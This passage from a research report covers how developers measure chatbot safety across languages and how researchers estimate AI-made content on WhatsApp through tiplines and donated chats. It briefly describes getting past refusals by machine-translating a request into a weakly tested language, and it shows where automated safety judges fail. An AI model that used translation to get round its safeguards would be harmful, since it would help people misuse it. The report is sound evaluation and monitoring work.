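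Even in French, a response could be acceptable by accident. One prompt told the model to avoid technical subjects such as space travel, then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the first crewed Moon landing. The model wrongly decoded it as a question about the world's largest country, and its response counted as safe because it had failed at the task.

### Where people and the automated judge disagreed

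The judge and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages:

| Japanese | Telugu | Mandarin | Farsi | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.9% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 8.9% | 8.3% | 6.7% |

Japanese is at the top of this list and Swahili is not on it, so poor reading of low-resource languages does not by itself explain the pattern. The human graders may account for part of it. Most languages had few graders, and Farsi had only one, so a strict grader would make the judge look worse than a lenient one would. The figures may also combine disagreements about whether a response was acceptable with disagreements about whether it was a refusal. In French, the judge and the human graders disagreed about acceptability in only 3% of cases, but they disagreed about refusal in 8% on two of the three sets of prompts.

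The judge and the human grader disagreed most often about responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. One user asked whether a named person's lock of hair could be used for a DNA test. The response described the condition the hair had to be in and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted it because of the warning, while the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test. Anthropic describes a similar failure in Fable 5.1, which declined to name a dose for an injected drug but then described how to inject it more safely. Many of these responses discouraged drug use, and Anthropic says it deliberately grades them strictly.

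Human graders didn't have a consistent rule for such cases either. The Cantonese grader accepted a response that explained how to make a fake video of a public figure, because the guidelines allowed such responses if they included a warning. The grader considered that rule questionable, and a grader in another language who gave less weight to warnings would have rejected it. Some of the differences between languages may therefore be differences between graders, although Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to differences in what the models wrote.

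The Farsi tests exposed other weaknesses in the judge. Farsi refusals often start with an explanation, and the judge missed refusals that did not come at the beginning. It also reached different verdicts on the English and Farsi versions of a ballad about a man (Caleb in English, Perto in Farsi) who defends his town with illegal ammunition. In another case, a model refused to reveal defence secrets in both languages, and the judge accepted both responses even though the Farsi one ended by recommending apps such as Telegram for passing on such information.

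Translation can change whether a request is harmful. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test for a copyright violation, but a Canadian grader assessed the Cantonese responses partly under Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright had expired. Vij and colleagues recommend rewriting prompts for each place, adding separate labels for gibberish and off-topic responses, using several graders per language and running each test more than once. Their main results come from a single run per language, though repeat runs in English and Japanese were reasonably consistent.

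### How an average hides a language

Suppose a model responds safely to 98% of harmful requests in nine languages and 60% in a tenth. The overall score depends on how the tester combines them:

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average | (9 × 98 + 60) / 10 | 94.2% |
| Speaker-weighted, tenth language has 2% of speakers | 0.98 × 98 + 0.02 × 60 | 97.2% |
| Speaker-weighted, tenth language has 30% of speakers | 0.70 × 98 + 0.30 × 60 | 86.6% |
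| Worst language | Lowest of the ten | 60% |

An unweighted average counts every language equally. It is useful for comparing two models on the same languages, but it depends heavily on which languages are included. Adding ten more languages with scores of 98% would raise the average to 96.1% without any change in the model.

A speaker-weighted average comes closer to what a typical person would experience. To estimate how many harmful responses a service produces, it would be better to weight each language by the number of harmful requests the service receives in it, which may be only weakly related to its number of speakers. With either weighting, a serious failure in a small language may barely change the average.

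The worst-language score matters most for deliberate misuse, because someone refused in English can machine-translate the request into another language. It also shows whether the model serves one group of people much less safely than everyone else. It should be reported with a comprehension score, because an attacker gains very little from a language in which the model produces gibberish.

The lowest score also depends partly on chance. If a model's true safe-response rate is 98% in all ten languages and the tester sends 100 requests in each, the lowest score will typically be 95% or 96%. A tester should therefore repeat the test in the lowest-scoring language with new requests before concluding that the model has a problem there.

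A combined score still puts a limit on how bad the worst language can be. With equal numbers of requests in *n* languages, the lowest possible score is

lowest score = 100 − *n* × (100 − average)

If Anthropic used equal numbers of tests in its seven languages, Fable 5.1's score of 94.67% without a system prompt could mean 100% in six languages and only 62.7% in the seventh, or, less extremely, 97% in six and about 81% in the seventh. The score of 99.53% in the chat app is much more reassuring, because no language could be below 96.7%. Over 100 languages, an average of 99.53% would allow one language to be as low as 53%, so separate results for each language matter more as the number of languages grows.

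Averages over types of harm have the same weakness. Jailbreaking makes up 36% of the full set in the institutes' exercise, so it heavily affects a language's overall score. Both models gave acceptable responses to more than 90% of French jailbreaking prompts that disguised forbidden words, but to 20% of those that manipulated the format of the answer.

### What developers can see after release

Developers keep looking for misuse after releasing a model. Google's report on Gemini 4 has a section on monitoring and account enforcement, and Anthropic mentions real-time monitoring and later investigation. Developers also publish reports on accounts they have caught misusing their models. These reports can contain evidence that laboratory tests don't provide, such as what somebody actually asked for, how the requests changed over several weeks, and whether several accounts worked together.

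A count of banned accounts depends on the detector as well as on the amount of abuse. Suppose 100 people misuse a service in English and 100 in Hausa, and the company detects 80 of the English cases and 30 of the Hausa ones. Readers of its report might conclude that misuse in Hausa was less than half as common. To correct for this, the company would have to estimate its miss rate in each language, for instance by having Hausa speakers read a random sample of conversations that the detector had not flagged.

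A developer also can't see what people do with a model they run on their own computers. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, a use it advises against, because anyone who downloads the model can use it that way. If someone asks a private copy of Google's open model Gemma 4 for harmful help in Igbo, Google has no account to investigate or conversation to read.

The developer loses sight of the text again when a user copies it into a private group. The developer may have a complete record of someone drafting a rumour in Swahili and still not know whether anyone posted it. Members of the group see the rumour but usually cannot tell that a chatbot wrote it.

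### Should developers test more languages?

The main argument for concentrating on English and a few other large languages is that developers should first test for the misuse that could do the most damage. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the company focuses on weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and manipulation because its early research suggested that severe harm was most likely there. Evaluating whether a model could help build a biological weapon requires scarce experts, most of whom work in English. An extra month of their time may well prevent more harm than testing another set of translated fraud requests.

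Testing many languages is also a lot of work. If three native speakers graded one model's answers to the institutes' 699 prompts, they would make about 2,100 judgements per language, and the developer would have to repeat this for every major release. Even governments have trouble finding graders, as the single Farsi grader shows. Machine translation still leaves much of the work, because translations into Cantonese kept drifting into Mandarin and needed heavy correction.

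Grave misuse doesn't have to take place in English, so safeguards have to recognise a request about weapons in any language the model understands well enough to answer. Marx and Dunaiski's small test suggests that simple translation is less of a risk than it was in 2023. A developer could check this fairly cheaply by translating a few hundred of its most dangerous English prompts into many languages and counting how many get past the full set of safeguards. It would need native speakers only for the translations and the responses that got through.

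Focusing on catastrophic misuse also leaves out much of the harm people encounter most often. Most of the requests that people in Nigeria wrote for TukaBench concerned physical harm or fraud. None of these is nearly as severe as a biological weapon, but a model that helps with such requests in Hausa can do so many times a day. Lucas and colleagues found that few AI safety studies cover low-resource languages in any depth, so developers can't assume that outside researchers will fill the gap.

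Vij and colleagues suggest the more limited aim of adding tests written in the languages of the countries where developers offer their models, especially languages the developers officially support. People need to label only enough answers to correct for the judge's errors, though they would have to label many more if the judge barely did better than chance.

Anthropic has tested Fable 5.1 in seven languages and could publish a rate for each, instead of a single rate, without new translators or graders, so the cost of testing is no reason to withhold the results. Attackers can find out which language to use by trying a few translations, even if a developer withholds a low score for fear of helping them. A hospital or school choosing a chatbot usually can't run a proper test, so it needs the published rates more.

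## What tiplines reveal about encrypted chats

Members of an encrypted chat can show outsiders a suspicious message by forwarding it to a tipline, usually a WhatsApp number run by fact-checkers. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) studied a tipline from India's 2019 general election. It received 67% of the images that had been shared more than 100 times in a large sample of public WhatsApp groups. Tips are much less useful for estimating how much of the circulating content is AI-made, because people choose which messages to forward.

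### From forwarded message to answer

The most common election claim sent to the 2019 tipline was false advice that people missing from the voter list should ask for a "challenge vote", and that there would be a new poll wherever "tender votes" passed 14%. The tipline received it 2,121 times, in 213 wordings and five languages.

Fact-checkers could not answer each of these messages separately, so tiplines rely on software. When a tip arrives, the software groups it with any near-duplicates among earlier tips and looks for an existing fact-check of the same claim. If there is one, the sender gets it immediately. Otherwise, the sender gets an answer after a fact-checker has reviewed the tip.

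A fact-check can take days to appear. Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, analysed 580 text tips that 451 people sent to Indian fact-checkers in the spring of 2021. On average, a fact-check appeared 2.2 days after the first tip for claims in English, 3.0 days for Hindi and 3.2 days for Telugu. In the 2019 data, half of all tips about a typical claim arrived within about five hours. The two studies cover different elections, but together they suggest that most people who ask about a new claim do so before anyone has checked it.

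Fact-checkers gave no verdict on about two-thirds of the 580 tips, marking them as out of scope, inconclusive or in need of more information. Some people asked what the capital of India was, and one wrote in romanised Hindi that the matter was serious and asked for somebody to talk to them.

### How software recognises the same claim

For images, the 2019 study used PDQ, a Facebook program that reduces each image to a hash, a string of ones and zeros. Saving the image in another format changes only a few digits. To compare two images, the software counts the positions where their hashes differ, and this count is called the distance. For example, the short hashes 10110010 and 10110110 differ at one position, so their distance is 1.

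The study treated two images as the same if the distance between their PDQ hashes was below 31. It gives the length of a hash as 64 bits, which must be a mistake, because more than a third of pairs of unrelated images would then match by chance. PDQ hashes have 256 bits, and at that length chance matches are extremely unlikely.

Image hashes work equally well for images in any language. But they capture only what an image looks like, so the same rumour in two different pictures produces two unrelated hashes. More than 40% of the images sent to the 2019 tipline were newspaper pages or other pictures with text, where the claim is mostly in the words.

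Text needs a different method, because people reword what they pass on. One message in Kazemi, Gaffney and colleagues (2021), in *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking*, says that a barber's napkin touches at least five noses. Another says that the barber rubs four or five people's noses with a towel. One fact-check could answer both. The software therefore turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction:

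cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The dot again means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The software treats two messages as a match if their similarity passes a threshold.

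Good embedding models existed for English but not for several Indian languages. The team, which included staff of Meedan, a non-profit that makes tipline software, therefore used an English model as a teacher. They gave a multilingual student model pairs of sentences, each an English sentence *s* and its translation *t*, and trained it to reduce

error = (T(s) − S(s))² + (T(s) − S(t))²

T(s) is the teacher's embedding of the English sentence, and S(s) and S(t) are the student's embeddings of the sentence and its translation. The error is small only if both student embeddings are close to T(s). A rumour in Tamil should then end up near the same rumour in English.

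### Matching in languages with less data

Native speakers judged whether pairs of messages made the same claim. The team then looked for the similarity threshold that best reproduced their judgements in each language:

| Language | Pairs judged | Matching pairs (approx.) | Best F1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 398 | 60 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Hindi | 399 | 84 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Malayalam | 604 | 42 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
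| Bengali | 644 | 39 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Tamil | 298 | 33 | 0.57 | 0.96 |

The Tamil score is imprecise because it rests on only about 33 matching pairs, but two widely used embedding models did even worse in Tamil, at 0.50 and 0.26. The team chose many pairs that were neither obvious matches nor obviously unrelated, which makes the test harder than a random sample. Nearly identical wording can also cause false matches. For example, one message warned of a fake picture of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and another used almost the same words about the cricketer Virat Kohli.

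The best thresholds vary widely between languages, as they do for guard models. With a single threshold of 0.90 for all five languages, F1 was 0.73, and 65 of the 89 errors the team inspected were missed matches. Meedan's working system automatically grouped messages with similarity above 0.95 and left less similar pairs for fact-checkers to confirm or reject. That threshold is cautious for English but slightly below the best one for Tamil and Bengali, so the software may sometimes merge different claims in those languages and send people the wrong answer.

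Matching can also work between languages. The team had a journalist check groups of tips from the 2019 election by reading three messages from each. In 137 groups, the three messages were in more than one language, and the journalist found the same claim across languages in 132 of them. This matters when, for example, a Tamil speaker sends in a rumour that has been fact-checked only in English. *Matching Tweets With Applicable Fact-Checks Across Languages* (2022) addressed the same problem.

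Kazemi and colleagues report their scores by language, not by script, so the results don't show how well matching works on romanised text. The 2021 tips did include romanised Hindi. Shahi and Hale had to correct the language labels of 36 tips by hand, and translated all the Hindi and Telugu tips into English before grouping them.

### The 2019 Indian election tipline

The tipline ran from March to June 2019, and its operators advertised it in the press and on Facebook. Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues compared the tips with messages from more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about politics, and with political images from ShareChat, an Indian social network:

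| | Tipline | Public groups | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 88,662 | 668,829 | – |
| Different texts | 37,823 | 445,767 | – |
| Images | 48,978 | 1.3 million | 1.2 million |
| Different images | 34,655 | 977,246 | 401,137 |

After grouping near-duplicates, they found these overlaps with the public groups:

| | Images | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Tipline groups of near-duplicates that matched something in the public groups | 25% of 23,597 | 93% of 257 |
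| Items shared over 100 times in the public groups that also reached the tipline | 67% | 23% |
| Shares in public groups that came after the item reached the tipline | 38.9% | 32% |

The first row's figures for texts and images aren't comparable, so they don't show that texts are far better matched. The image figure covers every image people sent. The text figure covers only the 257 of 20,856 groups of messages whose claims could be checked and arrived in at least five different wordings. Claims that popular were likely to appear in public groups too.

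Coverage of popular items is the more useful result, and it is much higher for images than for texts. The 23% for texts is probably based on 119 popular messages, the number used in a similar comparison with published fact-checks. Only 12 of those 119 (10%) matched a fact-check or a fact-checked tweet, so the tipline caught about twice as many. Popular images on ShareChat were also more likely to reach the tipline. Images sent to it averaged 41 shares on ShareChat, against 29 for the rest.

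It is less clear how often the tipline received an item first, because the study's figures seem to conflict. About half of the images that appeared in both places reached the public groups first, but among the 10% shared most in those groups, about 80% reached the tipline first. If an image reaches the tipline first, all its shares in the public groups come after the tip, so well over half of all shares should come after the tip, but the study's figure is 38.9%.

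Kazemi and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two numbers, but both could be right if a few very popular images appeared in the public groups first, or if the 38.9% also counts images that nobody sent to the tipline. Even when an item reached the tipline first, it must already have been circulating somewhere, perhaps in private chats or in public groups outside the sample.

All of this validates the tipline against public groups, where people broadcast political messages to strangers, but is little evidence of how well it covers family chats or closed groups. Three-quarters of the image groups had no match in the public sample. Some of these images surely came from private chats, but the researchers had no sample of private chats to compare them with. A tipline could cover public groups well and still miss most of what relatives send each other.

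The study also predates the widespread use of generative AI, so it can't show whether AI-made items reach tiplines as reliably as other popular content. Some of its authors worked for Meedan, which has an interest in tiplines looking useful. Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2021) disclose this in an earlier version of the study, *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms*, and say that the research team works independently.

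### Why the share of AI-made tips misleads

Suppose *N* items circulate and a share *p* of them are AI-made. If people forward AI-made items to the tipline at rate *a* and other items at rate *b*, the tipline receives *Npa* AI-made items and *N*(1 − *p*)*b* others. Dividing the AI-made tips by all tips cancels *N*:

share of tips that are AI-made = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If 100 of 10,000 items are AI-made, *p* is 1%. If people forward 5% of the AI-made items and 1% of the rest to the tipline, it gets 5 AI-made items and 99 others. AI-made items then make up 4.8% of tips (5 / 104), nearly five times their true share.

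A researcher who knows the share of AI-made tips, *t*, can work backwards, but only with an estimate of *r* = *a*/*b*, how much more often people forward AI-made items:

p = t / (t + r(1 − t))

The same observation can therefore mean very different things. If 20% of tips are AI-made, the true share could be any of these:

| How often people forward AI-made items, relative to others | AI-made share of what circulates |
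|---|---|
| Half as often | 33.3% |
| Equally often | 20.0% |
| 5 times as often | 4.8% |
| 20 times as often | 1.2% |

People send tiplines what they doubt. A strange video of a film star selling an investment scheme invites doubt, but a well-written text message doesn't, even if a chatbot wrote it. The same tipline might therefore greatly overstate the amount of AI-made video in circulation and understate the amount of AI-written text.

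Forwarding rates also depend on how far an item has spread. If 10,000 people see a video, at least one of them is likely to send it to a tipline, but only the victim can report a scam written for one person. Tiplines are therefore good at finding mass rumours but bad at finding targeted fraud. To estimate *r* directly, researchers would need a sample of chats whose contents they know, such as donated chats, and a record of which messages the owners had forwarded to a tipline.

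### The Deepfakes Analysis Unit

India has had a tipline for suspected AI-made audio and video since March 2024, shortly before that year's general election. An alliance of Indian fact-checking and media organisations runs it as the Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU). Meta helped launch it and, in *MCA's WhatsApp Helpline* (2024), invites people to forward voice notes and videos to it.

Pamposh Raina, who heads the unit, describes the process in *Year of elections*. A chatbot asks the user for the file, and staff review it. If they suspect AI, they run several detection tools. If at least three tools indicate AI manipulation, the unit asks outside forensic experts for an analysis, then publishes a report and sends it to the user. The DAU says only whether the file is synthetic or authentic. Its partner fact-checkers assess whether the claim in the file is true, and the DAU includes their work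 in its replies.

Requiring three tools to agree prevents many false alarms but lets some fakes through. Suppose the unit used four tools, and each independently flagged 70% of AI-made files and 10% of genuine ones. At least three would agree on 65% of the AI-made files and on fewer than 0.4% of the genuine ones. Real tools aren't independent, because a noisy or very short clip can make all of them fail at once. They can also disagree outright, which Tattle's *What is the DAU* (2026) lists among the difficulties in preparing the unit's data for public release. Tattle is the DAU's technical partner and built much of its software.

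In its first months, the tipline received and reviewed hundreds of different audio and video files, mostly videos. Raina reports that the unit saw relatively few deepfakes during the election and more real videos with a synthetic audio track. Many others were crude edits made with basic software, which the unit calls cheapfakes, and some of these edits used an AI-generated voice. Audio was harder to judge, especially when it included music or background noise.

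More recent figures count people and partners rather than files. Over 10,000 people had used the chatbot by February 2025, according to Tattle's *Annual Report*, but these included fact-checkers from around the world. The tipline began with English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, and according to Tattle (2026), it added Urdu, Marathi and Bengali in December 2024. Biometric Update's *Aurigin.ai integration to boost audio analysis for deepfake detection collaboration* reports that the unit had 11 fact-checking organisations and six detection and forensics partners in October 2025.

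A high share of AI-made files at the DAU would be very weak evidence about WhatsApp as a whole. The unit asks for files that people suspect are AI-made, so *r* must be very large. It also doesn't accept text. The unit is mainly useful for finding individual cases of misuse. When the DAU reported voices made with ElevenLabs software, the AI company banned a series of users whose misuse it might not otherwise have noticed.

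### What fact-checkers' figures add

The Indian fact-checker BOOM reports that 219 of the items it debunked in 2025 (20.5%) were AI-generated, up from 108 (8.35%) in 2024. Alt News, also in India, checked 39 AI-generated images or videos in 2025. According to Dawn, the Pakistani fact-checking project iVerify analysed 1,026 claims over two years and described 2025 as the year AI-led misinformation transformed the digital landscape.

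These are counts of items checked, not tips received, which adds another stage of selection. Editors decide what to check, and they may prefer a deepfake of a general to a routine rumour about petrol prices. In the formula, *a* and *b* then become the chances that an item both reaches the fact-checkers and gets checked.

In BOOM's fact-checks, the ratio of AI-made to other items rose from about 0.09 to 0.26, a factor of 2.8. AI-made content might have become 2.8 times as common relative to everything else, or it might have stayed equally common while people and editors became 2.8 times as likely to pick it out. Both might also have changed. BOOM's percentages imply that its total number of fact-checks fell from about 1,290 to 1,070, so the AI-made share would have risen somewhat even if the number of AI-made items had stayed the same. The number of AI-made items doubled, though, which is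 consistent with a real increase, since AI tools improved a great deal in 2025.

Tips can also arrive too late or contain clips that are hard to verify. *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes* (Shaikh, 2025) reports that in June 2025, a fake news clip of the actor Shah Rukh Khan promoting an income app had already flooded WhatsApp groups when it reached the fact-checkers at Factly in Hyderabad. Factly's founder said detectors can't conclusively identify a fake shorter than about ten seconds, and that such clips were becoming more common.

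Tech Policy Press' *Five things 2025 taught us about AI deception and detection* describes another kind of damaged evidence, which a group of forensic experts received from Bolivia. The file was a recording of audio playing on another device, supposedly a leaked WhatsApp conversation with former president Evo Morales. Re-recording audio can remove the traces that detectors look for. If fact-checkers leave files like these out, they will undercount AI-made items.

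### Who does not send tips

To send a tip, a person has to doubt the message, know that the tipline exists and be willing to show the message to a stranger. Someone who believes a rumour has no reason to ask about it. Members of a propaganda group are unlikely to send its messages to fact-checkers, for the same reason they don't report them to WhatsApp. Victims of fraud may be too embarrassed to send a tip, or may realise what happened only after they have paid.

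Language also limits who sends tips. The 2021 elections took place in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry. Shahi and Hale analysed tips in English, Hindi and Telugu, the only languages with more than 100 fact-checked text tips. None of these is the main language of any of the five places that voted. Some tips came in Bengali and Tamil, but too few to qualify. On the 2019 tipline, Hindi and English made up 82% of the distinct messages with checkable claims, and its operators had advertised it most heavily in those two languages. A lack of Tamil tips may therefore mean only that few Tamil speakers had heard of the service.

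A small number of people also send a large share of the tips. In the 2021 data, 59 of the 451 users sent 189 of the 580 tips, almost a third. Shahi and Hale infer that each organisation has its own audience, because nobody's tips appeared at more than one. They may be right, but 392 of the users sent only one tip and so could not have appeared at two. The researchers received only anonymous identifiers, which protected the senders but meant the researchers could not tell whether they were mostly young, urban or male.

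### What happens when the money changes

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States, which paid independent organisations to check posts on its platforms. It replaced the programme there with notes written by users. The decision didn't directly close any WhatsApp tipline, and Meta was still supporting the DAU that October. But fact-checking organisations often run tiplines alongside their other work, so losing income from Meta could also affect the tiplines, especially if the company ends the programme in more countries.

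Cuts to a tipline's staff or advertising would affect its data as well as its service. Answers take longer with fewer staff, so people may stop asking, and fewer new users find the number when it is advertised less. Fewer tips then come in even if just as many rumours are circulating.

The share of AI-made tips can also change when a tipline drops a language, even if the chats themselves stay the same. For example, a tipline might receive 600 tips a month in Hindi, 90 of them AI-made, and 400 in Telugu, 10 of them AI-made, so that 10% are AI-made overall. If it closes its Telugu service, the share rises to 15% (90 of 600). Comparing only the languages served throughout the period would remove this error, but fact-checkers would have to publish their counts by language and record when each service opened or closed.

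## How much AI-generated content has been found on WhatsApp

In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Kiran Garimella, a researcher at Rutgers University, found fewer than a dozen AI-generated items among more than 2,000 that were widely forwarded on WhatsApp in rural India between August and October 2023. Tiplines only receive messages that people choose to send in, but Garimella could read whole groups because members had donated their messages. His count is therefore better evidence of what circulates, though only among the people who donated, and it is now three years old.

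### Joining public groups

Before researchers could collect donated chats, they mostly studied WhatsApp by joining public groups. For *Images and misinformation in political groups*, Garimella and Eckles (2020) searched Facebook, Twitter and Google for invite links to groups about Indian politics, discarded irrelevant ones by hand and joined more than 5,000 groups. Between October 2018 and June 2019, they collected over 5 million messages from more than 250,000 users, including 1.6 million images.

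WhatsApp offers no way to search for groups, so nobody can tell how well a collection of them represents even the public ones. About 24% of the groups collected appeared to belong to the BJP or to religious groups loosely supporting it, while 5% belonged to Congress, the main opposition party. The collection method also gives researchers every group's member list, and Garimella and Eckles acknowledge there are no agreed ethical norms for collecting such data.

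Three journalists labelled 2,500 of the images, 500 chosen at random and the 2,000 most shared. After weighting the results to represent the whole collection, Garimella and Eckles estimated that about 13% of shared images were misinformation. The journalists couldn't quickly determine whether another 42% were misinformation, so the true share may be much higher. Old pictures in a false context made up about 34% of the misinformation images, memes with invented quotes or statistics 30%, and edited photographs 10%.

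Garimella and Eckles also trained classifiers to recognise the misinformation. A neural network that examined the images was more than 95% accurate in some tests, but its accuracy fell as low as 55% on images from a different period, compared with 50% for guessing. It had presumably learned what misinformation looked like in particular months. Classifiers that used only who shared an image, where and when lost less accuracy over time, but they were right only about two-thirds of the time when distinguishing misinformation from images the journalists had cleared. Software for spotting AI-made images is likely to lose accuracy in the same way as the neural network each time a new image generator comes out.

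### How people donate their chats

Most people's chats are unlike public groups, where strangers discuss politics. *WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) introduces a tool that lets members of private groups donate the groups' messages, and *Data Donation on Social Media* (Garimella, 2025) describes how it works. After agreeing to take part, the donor scans a code that links the tool to their WhatsApp account, much as one would link a laptop. They then pick the groups to donate and answer some questions about consent.

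The tool copies messages from the two months before the donor joined the study and keeps collecting for two months afterwards, unless the donor disconnects it. It replaces names, phone numbers and email addresses with codes, and blurs faces in pictures before storing them.

Individual projects add their own limits. CORDIS's *Polarizing Chats?* describes a European-funded project in India and Brazil that doesn't ask for one-to-one chats. Field workers help people donate but never see the messages, which go straight to a secure server. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2025) also excluded groups with fewer than six members.

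### Objections to data donation

The most serious objection to data donation is that one member can donate a group's messages without the other members' consent. In a village in the Indian state of Jharkhand, 31 men donated messages from 164 groups with a median of 33 members. Those donations may have included messages from thousands of other people, most of whom presumably never heard of the study.

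The European project responds that large groups in India and Brazil are often semi-public, because administrators add members without properly asking them. This does make the groups less private, but someone who was added without being asked has not agreed to join the group or take part in the research.

Garimella and colleagues also argue that studying a message marked "forwarded many times" does little damage to anyone's privacy, because the message has already reached a wide audience. This is a good defence of reading the message itself, but it doesn't cover the surrounding conversation, and their annotators saw ten messages on either side of each viral one. In Jharkhand the annotator was a fact-checker from the village. His local knowledge made the labels better, but it may also have let him recognise his neighbours despite the anonymising codes.

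Automatic anonymisation also makes mistakes. Nemani and Garimella print several messages from a later Indian collection in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*. The software blanked out the amounts of college fees and pocket money in one message, but left the names of an election candidate and her husband in another. Software that misses those names, which were probably already in the news, could also miss the name of an ordinary group member.

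Donors may not understand what they are agreeing to. Garimella acknowledges that many people who donate social media data don't know how researchers collect, store or reuse it. The tool also depends on a library that reverse-engineers WhatsApp's web version, so a change by WhatsApp could break it.

The safeguards for data donation leave other group members dependent on the researchers' good conduct, which is a reason to collect as little as possible. None of this makes donation worse than joining public groups, where researchers may not have anyone's consent.

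### What the Indian study found

About 400 people in three villages in central and northern India donated the data for Garimella's study, which included over a million pieces of content from more than 1,000 WhatsApp groups. This is probably the same data as in the pilot that Garimella and Chauchard describe, which had 379 donors and 1,094 groups. Garimella looked for AI-generated content only among the items that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times", roughly one in 500. Annotators examined each of these by hand.

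The AI-made items they recognised were images and videos:

| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Misleading | Pictures of a futuristic building, presented as the new railway station in Ayodhya; the Israeli army in Gaza; Prime Minister Modi's likeness, presented as a natural phenomenon in Fiji |
| Political or religious | A muscular Hindu monk, with lips synchronised to a hateful speech about Muslims; a meme mocking Gandhi's non-violence |
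| Other | An erotic video; an inspirational video |

Garimella found no AI-written text. He suggests this may be because AI tools still wrote poor Hindi, or because readers couldn't tell AI text from human text. If readers couldn't tell, the result doesn't show whether any AI-written text was present.

In *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*, a 2024 election story by the news site Context, Garimella estimated that "maybe 1%" of what his team had seen was AI-made. This was a rough remark to a journalist, and it is higher than the 0.55% implied by his written count of 11 items in 2,000. Both figures are low, and they share errors that matter more than the difference between them.

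### How uncertain is 1%?

Suppose annotators find 20 AI-made items among 2,000, so that the observed share *p* is 0.01 and the sample size *n* is 2,000. If the 2,000 were a random sample, a standard method, the Wilson interval, would give the range of true shares compatible with this result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. The numbers work out as

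(0.01096 ± 0.00447) / 1.0019 ≈ 0.65% to 1.5%

The formula accounts only for random sampling error, so the result may be less precise than it looks. It assumes that the annotators recognised every AI-generated item and that the items were drawn independently from the chats the researchers wanted to study.

If annotators overlook some AI-made items and never raise a false alarm, the true share is the observed share divided by their recall:

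| Share of AI-made items that annotators recognise | AI-made items among the 2,000 | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 1% |
| 50% | 40 | 2% |
| 25% | 80 | 4% |
| 10% | 200 | 10% |

If annotators recognise only half of the AI-made items, the true share lies above the interval. False alarms would instead make the estimate too high. If annotators wrongly labelled one genuine item in 200 as AI-made, about 10 of the 20 items labelled AI-made would be genuine.

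Garimella doesn't measure what share of the AI-generated items his annotators caught. Some of the items he lists, such as Gandhi rushing musical instruments and spinning wheels to Gaza, are obviously artificial, so the count may consist largely of the easiest cases. Blurring faces could make fakes harder to recognize, because a face is one of the best places to look for signs of one. Sound can sometimes reveal a fake too. Among the British fact-checks of videos in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), the suspected AI elements were in the pictures in 26 cases and in the audio in 21.

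People disagree about what is AI-made even when they have help. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 91,452 posts on X that other users had flagged as misleading in written notes. A language model read the notes and classified about 5% of the posts as AI-made. Three research assistants then checked 400 posts, with the notes in front of them. They judged 75% of the model's AI-made posts to be AI-made, but also 22% of the others. If those rates held for the whole collection, the assistants would have called about a quarter of the posts AI-made:

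0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.22 ≈ 25%

The assistants may have labelled too much content as AI-generated, or the model too little. The estimate changes fivefold depending on which labels are used, a far larger error than the Wilson interval covers.

The choice of donors can distort the result just as much. Garimella and Chauchard report that fewer than 15% of a random sample agreed to donate. Suppose exactly 15% agree and 1% of the viral items in their chats are AI-made, while the share in everyone else's chats is 3%. The share for the whole population is then

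0.15 × 1% + 0.85 × 3% = 2.7%

Nobody knows whether people who refuse to share their chats have more or less AI-generated content in them than people who agree. People who run propaganda groups or swap pornography have obvious reasons to refuse, and so do people who value their privacy. Apart from refusals, the villagers in Garimella's study were not a random sample.

The items also aren't independent, because neighbours belong to the same groups and receive the same forwards. If this overlap reduced the effective sample size from 2,000 items to 500, the interval would widen to about 0.4–2.3%.

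Collecting more messages of the same kind would narrow the interval but not fix these problems. With 56,000 viral items and a measured share of 1%, the interval would be about 0.9–1.1%. But if annotators recognised only a quarter of the AI-made items, the true share would be 4%.

### India, Indonesia and Colombia

Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues used the same tool in three countries. They did not report how much of the content was AI-generated, but their results show how much misinformation reached ordinary people's groups and how much such results depend on the donors.

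| | India | Indonesia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | 31 Hindu men from one village | 74 university students | 75 adults from several regions |
| Period | June–August 2023 | March–July 2024 | February–August 2024 |
| Private groups | 164 | 97 | 140 |
| Viral messages | 604 | 177 | 610 |
| Misinformation | 26% | 30.5% | 10.5% |
| Hate speech | 19.6% | 2.8% | 0.5% |

Indonesia's sample of 177 messages is too small to distinguish its share of misinformation from India's, as it gives an interval of roughly 24–38%. Colombia's share is clearly lower in these samples, but this may not hold for Colombians in general, because the Colombian donors came from a database of people interested in research and were probably better educated and further to the left than average. No Muslims took part in the Indian village, although they are a significant part of the population.

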